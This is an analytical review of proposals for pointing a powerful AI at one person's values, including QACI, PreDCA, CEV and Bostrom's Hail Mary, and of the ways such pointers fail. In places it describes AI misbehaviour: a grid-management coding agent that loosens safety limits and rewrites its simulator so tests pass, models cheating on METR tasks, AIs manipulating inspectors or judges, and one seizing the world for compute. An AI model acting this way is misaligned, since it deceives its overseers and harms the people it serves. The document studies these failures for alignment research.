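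Another reader noted that even 25 ordinary decisions could cause trouble. Suppose one of them is whether to buy shares in a small company that would later build a dangerous AI. That AI would know that its existence depended on the inspection, so it would have a reason to fill its world with whatever persuades inspectors. An inspector who looked at a random street in that world might see a billboard with convincing arguments and instructions for building the AI. Looking would then be dangerous even if the decision was as trivial as which shoe to lace first.

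A third reader doubted that marketing worlds would be bad, because the things people value tend to occur together. Someone who designs a car for speed and efficiency gets an aerodynamic car without asking for one, and a society that is rich, free and well educated probably has little crime. Armstrong replied that the best world on one measure need not be good on another. An AI asked for the lowest possible abortion rate could produce a world where nobody conceives.

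This is the important disagreement for a pointer that nearly refers to Alice. For moderate improvements, the third reader is probably right, since most things that please Bob or a good imitation of Alice would also please her. Armstrong's argument applies to the extremes, and a stronger AI can reach more of them. He later largely agreed that carefully modelling what we already know about our preferences and uncertainty would deal with the problem, but thought some limit on optimization might still be useful.

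### A more valuable target

Other people also have more reason to interfere with the pointer when the AI is powerful. Suppose an attempt to impersonate Alice costs a million dollars and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. It is worthwhile only if control of the AI is worth more than a billion dollars. Nobody would spend that much to control her meetings, but a rival company or a government might do so to control an AI that could design weapons or run an industry. The simulators in the malign-prior argument would also focus on such an AI.

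Under QACI, capturing the AI's goal would be very valuable from the start. The design Leake describes produces a single action and then halts, and she expects this action to build and launch a better AI. Whoever captured the first AI's goal would therefore also capture the goal of its more powerful successor.

Normalization makes a successful impersonation less valuable, because an impostor with 0.1 per cent of the weight can take at most about 0.1 per cent of Alice's scale. But impostors can still try to get more weight. An early cutoff also helps, as it does against drugs and threats.

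### Discarding ambiguous hypotheses

PreDCA requires exactly one agent to qualify as the user, which offers some protection against strange candidates and impostors. An impostor who gets within the threshold alongside Alice gains nothing.

The AI may discard the true hypothesis, as it did when Bob launched the AI for Alice, and this becomes more likely as the AI learns more about the world. Suppose each other agent in the room has a 1 per cent chance of passing the test for a user, independently of the rest. If a crude model of the room contains 10 other agents, there is a 90 per cent chance that only Alice passes. A detailed model that also includes teams, assistants and parts of people's brains might contain 300, and the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The AI would then be left mostly with hypotheses too crude to include the other candidates.

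The rule also makes sabotage easier. A rival who cannot take control of the AI may settle for stopping it from serving Alice. To do that, the rival only needs to put one more qualifying agent in the room, such as a fast chatbot on a nearby computer. The AI will then reject the accurate description.

### Limited optimization

Another approach is to make the AI optimize less strongly. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the plans a competent human might come up with. It ranks the plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If the base contains a million equally likely plans and q is 0.1 per cent, the AI picks from the best thousand.

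Suppose the highest-scoring of the million plans is to make edited copies of Alice. A maximizer would choose it, while the quantilizer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. In general, quantilization raises the probability of any plan by a factor of at most 1/q. So if ordinary plans cause an expected harm of c, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q, whatever the error in the formula.

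Quantilizing limits performance. If the base contains no plan that would cure a disease, the quantilizer cannot find one. The risk also grows with repeated use. If the AI makes a thousand separate choices of this kind, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the bad plan, the chance that it picks the plan at least once is about 63 per cent.

Quantilization does not fix the division of resources either. Suppose the base distribution contains every whole-number division of a million units between Alice and the wrong referent, all equally likely. The thousand divisions that score highest on the original, unnormalized formula give Alice between about 580 and 1,580 units, so she still gets roughly 0.1 per cent. A quantilizer avoids rare and extreme plans, but here many plans similar to the bad ones are nearly as bad and score nearly as well.

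Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, analysed a related method. Their agent chooses a probability distribution P over its possible policies by maximizing

λ × (expected score) − KL(P‖P₀)

Here P₀ is a distribution over the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designers' preferences. KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P departs from it, and λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent behaves like P₀, and at very high λ it simply maximizes the score. They proved that, however few bits the designers can convey about what they want, some scoring rule and some positive λ do better than P₀. They assumed only that some of the policies in P₀ may turn out better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' law, but it doesn't give the designers a way to find the right λ, and a wrong choice could be very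 harmful if the AI is already powerful.

Limited optimization fits QACI poorly. One commenter on Leake's dialogue wanted an AI that starts to work at modest ability and that people make stronger only as far as necessary, but suspected that a QACI AI would have to be strongly superintelligent to do anything useful. The formula describes entire universes, and a weak AI might learn very little from it about Alice's answer. Leake also expects that an AI that cares only about the score of its output would, if it could, take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. Her plan therefore relies on confining the AI so that it can influence the world only through its output.

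### Evidence on over-optimized proxies

Researchers have studied what happens when an AI optimizes a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The work described here shows how a small error in a goal can become important. It is only indirect evidence about errors of reference, because none of it tests a pointer to a person.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known experiments in 2022. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the answers against the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Proxies that were larger or had more training data generally did better. These models and training methods are now old, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people.

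Marklund and colleagues explain theoretically why the result could be catastrophic rather than merely disappointing. They compare two cases. In the first, an AI follows a policy chosen without any knowledge, like a humanoid robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. In the second, a fully informed AI pursues a goal unrelated to what its designers want, and may rearrange the world completely and do far more damage than the robot. They define a catastrophe as a result whose value is below a safety threshold V, which lies between the values of these two outcomes.

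Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' preferences that the AI's goal must contain if the expected result is to reach V:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V‖ε)

Here ε is slightly more than the average result of pursuing an unrelated goal, and KL(V‖ε) compares two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. The quantity p is the highest chance that a fully informed AI has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. The designers must then convey at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, if p is one in a billion, and at least 500 terabytes if p is one in 10^15. The requirement grows as 1/p because most safe outcomes are impossible in the actual environment, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

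They give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns points for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. A weak agent that made random changes would hardly get any of its code accepted.

The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. Human preferences are much more orderly. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the values of different groups must still be independent. Marklund and colleagues leave other patterns to future work. The proof also assumes that the designers fix the goal before the AI learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could do better by continuing to learn what people want.

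A formal value pointer is meant to meet the information requirement by reference. If it picks out Alice correctly, her brain or her considered answer supplies the information, so the designers never have to write it down. If it picks out a simulator with no interest in human affairs, the AI is like the fully informed agent with an unrelated goal. Bob is an intermediate case because he shares many of Alice's values, and the theorem gives no simple way to tell whether he shares enough.

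METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, has run into a related problem in measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Some models have cheated on METR's tasks, and the estimated time horizon can depend on how evaluators score those attempts. This is evidence that capable models sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task, but it doesn't directly show whether such a model would exploit an ambiguity in whom it serves.

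## Which schemes are exposed to which errors

No published scheme avoids all five errors, and a scheme that resists simulators well may be easy for Bob to get into. The brain-scan definition, QACI and PreDCA all try to pick out one person with a formula. Other proposals refer to a group of people, unknown AIs or a concept an AI has learned, and they fail at different points.

### Five more ways to refer

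The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, revised indirect normativity in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that an AI has but doesn't report. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone while people see nothing wrong. ARC's revision assumes that people can get the AI to report such knowledge honestly. The AI predicts a future in which ordinary people live under its protection and judge how things are going. People today choose the judges they would trust, perhaps themselves after another day of thought, and those judges choose others in turn. The scheme finds Alice in the AI's own predictions, so nobody has to turn her into a program or place her at an imaginary computer.

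June Ku's MetaEthical.AI assumes far more information. Ku supposes that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for a decision algorithm that has steps corresponding to what happens in the brain, summarizes the person's behaviour briefly, and makes the person look as reasonable as possible. It then works out what standards the person uses to decide what to value, and what follows from those standards. The reference to Alice comes from the input, because whoever supplies the model has already marked which part of the world is her brain.

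Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, refers to humanity. The AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought for longer and understood themselves better, as far as their wishes agree. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a wiki page on the theory behind CEV, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

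A pointer to humanity needs a rule about who belongs. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the rule should include embryos, people with severe dementia, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds. He also asks whether each half of a split-brain patient's brain should have its own weight. Several errors that affect a pointer to Alice become questions about membership here.

Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014) proposes a fallback for designers who can't implement anything better in time. The AI would follow the lead of superintelligent AIs that other civilizations may have built elsewhere in the universe or in other universes. In one version, our AI imagines an alien AI receiving a message requesting a program for ours to run. Our AI then predicts the reply and acts on it, without sending the message.

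In another version, the designers make their AI want alien AIs to build a "cookie", a small object that takes few resources to make, such as a particular one-megabyte file. Our AI can't build cookies in distant places, so it offers the alien AIs some influence over what it does here in return for building them. Neither side can contact the other, so each has to predict what the other would do. Bostrom hopes that some of the alien AIs care about the civilizations that build AIs and would use their influence to help us.

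In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth proposes learning to read the concepts in a trained AI, finding one that makes a good goal, and redirecting the AI's planning towards it, rather than writing a definition. That concept could in principle be the AI's concept of Alice. The plan depends on natural abstraction, the idea that very different minds arrive at the same concepts because of how the world works. Wentworth's example is a gas in a box. Collisions soon scramble the motions of individual molecules, so only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would therefore all use those quantities. If people resemble gases in this respect, the AI's concept of Alice would have sensible boundaries that nobody had to specify.

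### Exposure by scheme

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks a published point about a scheme. The unmarked points and all the ratings are inferences from how each scheme picks out a person.

| Scheme | Copy or simulation | Another agent nearby | Corrupted state | Larger or smaller system | The AI itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-scan definition | High: a simulator's program may be the simplest† | Low, unless someone mixes up recordings | Medium: only before the recording ends | High: may pick the whole universe† or a habit | Low, unless H runs the AI† |
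| QACI | Medium: excludes later copies, but not hijacked simulations† | High: anyone who can sign the answer | High: someone can threaten Alice on the altered day | High: everyone who shapes the answer | High if an AI can forge the signature† |
| PreDCA | Medium: the simulator must displace Alice† | High: a second agent in the room† | Medium: long coercion misleads it | High: a team or part of a brain may qualify | Medium: excludes AIs it builds†, may admit older ones |
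| ARC's revision | Medium: depends on the AI's predictions | Low: starts from known people | Medium: judges may be biased† | Low: whole people in ordinary life | High: may report only what judges would believe† |
| MetaEthical.AI | Low if the causal model is accurate | Low: the model marks the brains | Medium: inherits the brain's condition | Medium: leaves out notes and teams | Low, unless an AI supplies the model |
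| CEV | Undecided: digital minds may count† | Undecided: who is a member† | Low for later changes† | Undecided: half-brains may count† | Undecided: AIs may count† |
| Hail Mary | High: alien AIs may multiply themselves† | High: refers to strangers by design† | No person to corrupt | Medium: needs a way to detect agents† | Low: can exclude AIs that it affects† |
| Learned concept | Medium: may cover copies | Low if the AI knows Alice well | High: no built-in cutoff | Medium: relies on natural boundaries† | Medium: may shift as the AI learns |

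The daggers partly reflect which schemes have attracted critics. Soto, in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, remarked that PreDCA's weak links are easier to find because the scheme is so concrete, and admitted that this might be unfair to it. MetaEthical.AI has no daggers and good ratings, but the ratings depend on Ku's assumption that the AI starts with a complete and accurate causal model. Anyone building that model would have to decide where a brain ends and how to tell whether the whole model describes a simulation.

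### What each safeguard costs

Designers can make the evidence about Alice more specific by recording her for longer. This excludes Bob, since he would have to behave like her in more situations to match the recording, but simulators can copy a long recording as easily as a short one.

Bostrom describes a similar failure. Suppose the designers define the cookie as a file containing the human genome, hoping that only AIs from human-like civilizations could produce it. If the universe is small, probably no other species shares our genome, so no alien AI can find the recipe. A universe large enough for another species to share our genome also contains civilizations with almost every other genome, many of which will have had the same idea. An advanced AI could then build a cookie from almost any genome and expect some young AI to want it. So even a definition as specific as the human genome doesn't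 make our AI trade with the AIs we wanted.

A description by causal role can exclude distant agents but still pick out the wrong nearby one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes an AI that wakes up in a room with its user, in a short causal loop that includes no distant agent. But anything else in the room may be in the loop too. Kosoy warns that if the designers set the threshold for agency wrongly or leave another agent in the room, they risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's teleporter fuses him with an insect.

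Bostrom excludes candidates based on their causal relations to other AIs. If every alien AI that builds a cookie has equal influence, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself, so he suggests counting only AIs that no other AI brought into existence. An alien AI could still increase its share by preventing others from arising, and our AI could also prevent others from arising if that changed whose cookies counted. To remove our AI's incentive, he would exclude every AI that ours could affect, including by allowing it to exist. Like PreDCA's rule about precursors, this exclusion stops an AI from creating its own referent, but it doesn't make the remaining candidates trustworthy.

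A cutoff protects Alice from later tampering but also fixes her as she was at that point. Arbital motivates a cutoff with the example of a pill that would make you think secret murder is right. You shouldn't conclude that murder will be right once you have taken the pill. On this theory, "right" refers to the result of extrapolating your actual mind as it is now. The pill would change your later opinion but not that result, just as a pill that made you miscount apples wouldn't change how many are on the table.

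Fixing an AI's goals to a person's current values is dangerous if those values are badly wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to promote, among other things, glorious death in battle. The proposed remedy is extrapolation, in which the AI follows what the Greeks would have wanted after learning more and hearing more arguments. But the extrapolation has to distinguish valid arguments from those that merely change people's minds, so much depends on who chooses the arguments. Arbital mentions, for example, that a rotating pattern of pixels might hack a brain.

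Kosoy places PreDCA's cutoff at the point on the user's own timeline where the AI begins to influence them, not at a calendar date. ARC's revision has no such cutoff, and its judges can change as people normally do, but the AI then has to keep them safe and report honestly on whether they are. If the AI learns to say whatever would satisfy the judges, they won't notice that anyone has tampered with them.

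Requiring a unique user can leave the AI with no referent at all, as when PreDCA discards the true hypothesis because Alice and Bob both qualify. Bostrom's filter has a milder form of this problem, since the more AIs it excludes, the more likely it is that none remains. He thinks this may be a price worth paying, and his goal formula makes the price quite low. For positive values of U₁ it is

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂

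Here U₁ is the designers' best attempt at a goal, and U₂ is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of suitable alien AIs that build a cookie. The weight γ sets how much the cookies matter, and ε is a tiny number that makes them count even if U₁ is zero. If no alien AI qualifies, the U₂ terms drop out and the AI pursues U₁. PreDCA has no such fallback goal. Its designers could add one, but it would have to be safe by itself, and such a goal is hard to write.

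Small weights can also work in people's favour in Bostrom's formula. Suppose the attempt at U₁ fails and the AI values only paperclips, in proportion to the galaxies it can turn into them. If it controls 10^11 galaxies and γ is 0.1, raising U₂ by one percentage point is worth 0.1 per cent of U₁, or 10^8 galaxies. (Bostrom gives 10^9, but his formula yields 10^8.) Suppose also that the alien AIs capture 1 per cent of that, 1 per cent of them care about people at all, and this concern has 1 per cent of the influence over their decisions. People would still get 100 galaxies, even though the reference almost entirely misses its target. This outcome depends on alien AIs that nobody will ever observe.

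After PreDCA discards the ambiguous hypotheses, the rest may still disagree about who the user is. In the simplest version, the AI maximizes expected utility, using the utility of whoever is the user under each hypothesis. Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best rule. She suggests that the AI also infer each possible user's beliefs and then find the outcome of Nash bargaining among them, which maximizes the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. The outcome without a deal would be the policy from the simplest version. A counterfeit user then couldn't leave Alice worse off than under that policy, judged by her own beliefs. It might still get a large share of the gains, because Kosoy's outline doesn't say whether an improbable user should have less bargaining weight than a probable one.

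### How developed the schemes are in 2026

Nobody can build an AI on any of the eight schemes yet. They differ considerably in how much mathematics people have worked out for them and in whether anyone is adding to it.

PreDCA has the most active research programme behind it, although little of the current work concerns the pointer itself. Kosoy renamed it Physicalist Superimitation in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, published on 19 April 2023. A later note in that article renames it again, to Computational Superimitation, and changes the name of the underlying theory from infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism. The second change probably came after April 2025, because an article from that month still uses the older names.

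Kosoy describes the scheme as informal. She wants to start with a rigorous toy model under unrealistic assumptions, move to more realistic ones, and only then build anything. She gives this work second priority until the general theory of agents is much further along. Meanwhile, she has worked mainly on learning theory, such as systems that may give several answers to a question and count as correct if one of them is right.

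Kosoy's husband, Marcus Ogren, wrote up the April 2025 article, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, from her mathematics. It removes the restriction Soto had objected to, under which an AI could not treat running a computation as bad. The original bridge transform always allowed that more programs were running than the physical facts required, possibly every program. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst possibility its hypothesis allows. If it disliked a program, the worst case would always include that program, and no action could make a difference.

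Ogren and Kosoy replace the original bridge transform with a "conservative" version, which roughly keeps only the possibilities that involve no more computation than the physical facts imply. A hypothesis can now imply that a program isn't running, so an AI can try to prevent a simulated Alice's misery. The new version also lets a selfish agent with several copies weigh them in many ways, whereas the old one let it consider only the copy that was best off.

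Under the new transform, more precise beliefs about the world can add possibilities about which programs are running, which should never happen. An agent with no information about how physics and computation are related becomes certain that they are unrelated. Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory a bigger gap. Such a theory would give provable limits on regret, meaning how much worse an agent does than one that knew its environment from the start. Kosoy hopes to prove that the AI serves its user, which requires results of this kind.

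The repair concerns what an AI can value, so it does not change PreDCA's row in the table. In a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Ogren, who disclosed that he is married to Kosoy, wrote that the scheme gives the AI an "unhackable pointer to human values" and that its main importance is as a proof of concept. The unhackability claim seems right for tampering after the cutoff but too strong when another agent is in the room.

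A newer measure of agency fixes a weakness in how PreDCA infers goals. Under the old measure, "do exactly what Alice does" could score higher than her real goal. The new score is the length of the shortest program that would serve a goal at least as well as Alice does, minus the combined length of the goal and the beliefs she acts on. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Alice's behaviour exactly is about 100,000 bits long. The goal of imitating her also takes about 100,000 bits to describe, so it scores about 0. If her real goal and beliefs take 1,000 bits and the shortest program that serves that goal as well as she does takes 6,000, the goal scores 5,000.

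A commenter objected that a general-purpose search program may be short and, given a goal, could match almost any agent, so a brilliant planner might score little more than a mediocre one. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version to count running time as well as length. She also withdrew the original wording of a conjecture that an agent's behaviour almost determines its utility function, after readers pointed out that values can differ in situations the agent never enters. For example, a program that plays Go perfectly would play the same moves if it rated some losing position −1.01 instead of −1.

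QACI is more fully specified than PreDCA, because Leake and Persson wrote it out as formulas in 2023. Its missing parts include a signature that provably resists an AI and a way of combining the answers that attackers can't exploit. It is unclear whether anybody is still working on them. The brain-scan definition is also mathematically exact, but Christiano came to regard its method as mostly superseded.

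ARC's revision sketches how people could use a solution to eliciting latent knowledge, which ARC presented as an open problem. Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI as a program, which makes its definitions unusually explicit, but nobody could run it on a real brain or supply the causal model it needs. In 2014 Bostrom considered CEV far beyond anyone's ability to code, and Arbital's account states it in words. Bostrom's own fallback still needs a way to recognize superintelligent agents in an AI's model of the world, and a cookie recipe that other superintelligences could guess but civilizations like ours could not.

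Work on Wentworth's plan continues, but it is still basic theory. In 2023 and 2024 he and his colleagues concentrated on natural latents, pieces of information that many parts of a system each carry and that account for how the parts are related. For instance, one can estimate a gas's energy from any of many small regions of it. Alice's character might also be a natural latent, since it shows in almost any month of her life, but nobody has derived a concept of a person this way. *The Plan* reports that the main effort in 2025 moved to finding the next step, which Wentworth calls wide open. He is even less sure how a neural network represents such concepts than which concepts are natural.

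One reader objected that the theory seems to treat particular objects and general categories alike, although "this tree" and "tree" work differently. A pointer to Alice has to pick out one particular person. The reader also doubted that an AI would naturally share human concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds are built. The reader concluded that designers would have to direct the AI to something like CEV, but found it hard to see how anyone would connect the AI's planning to that concept, even if the AI had learned it.
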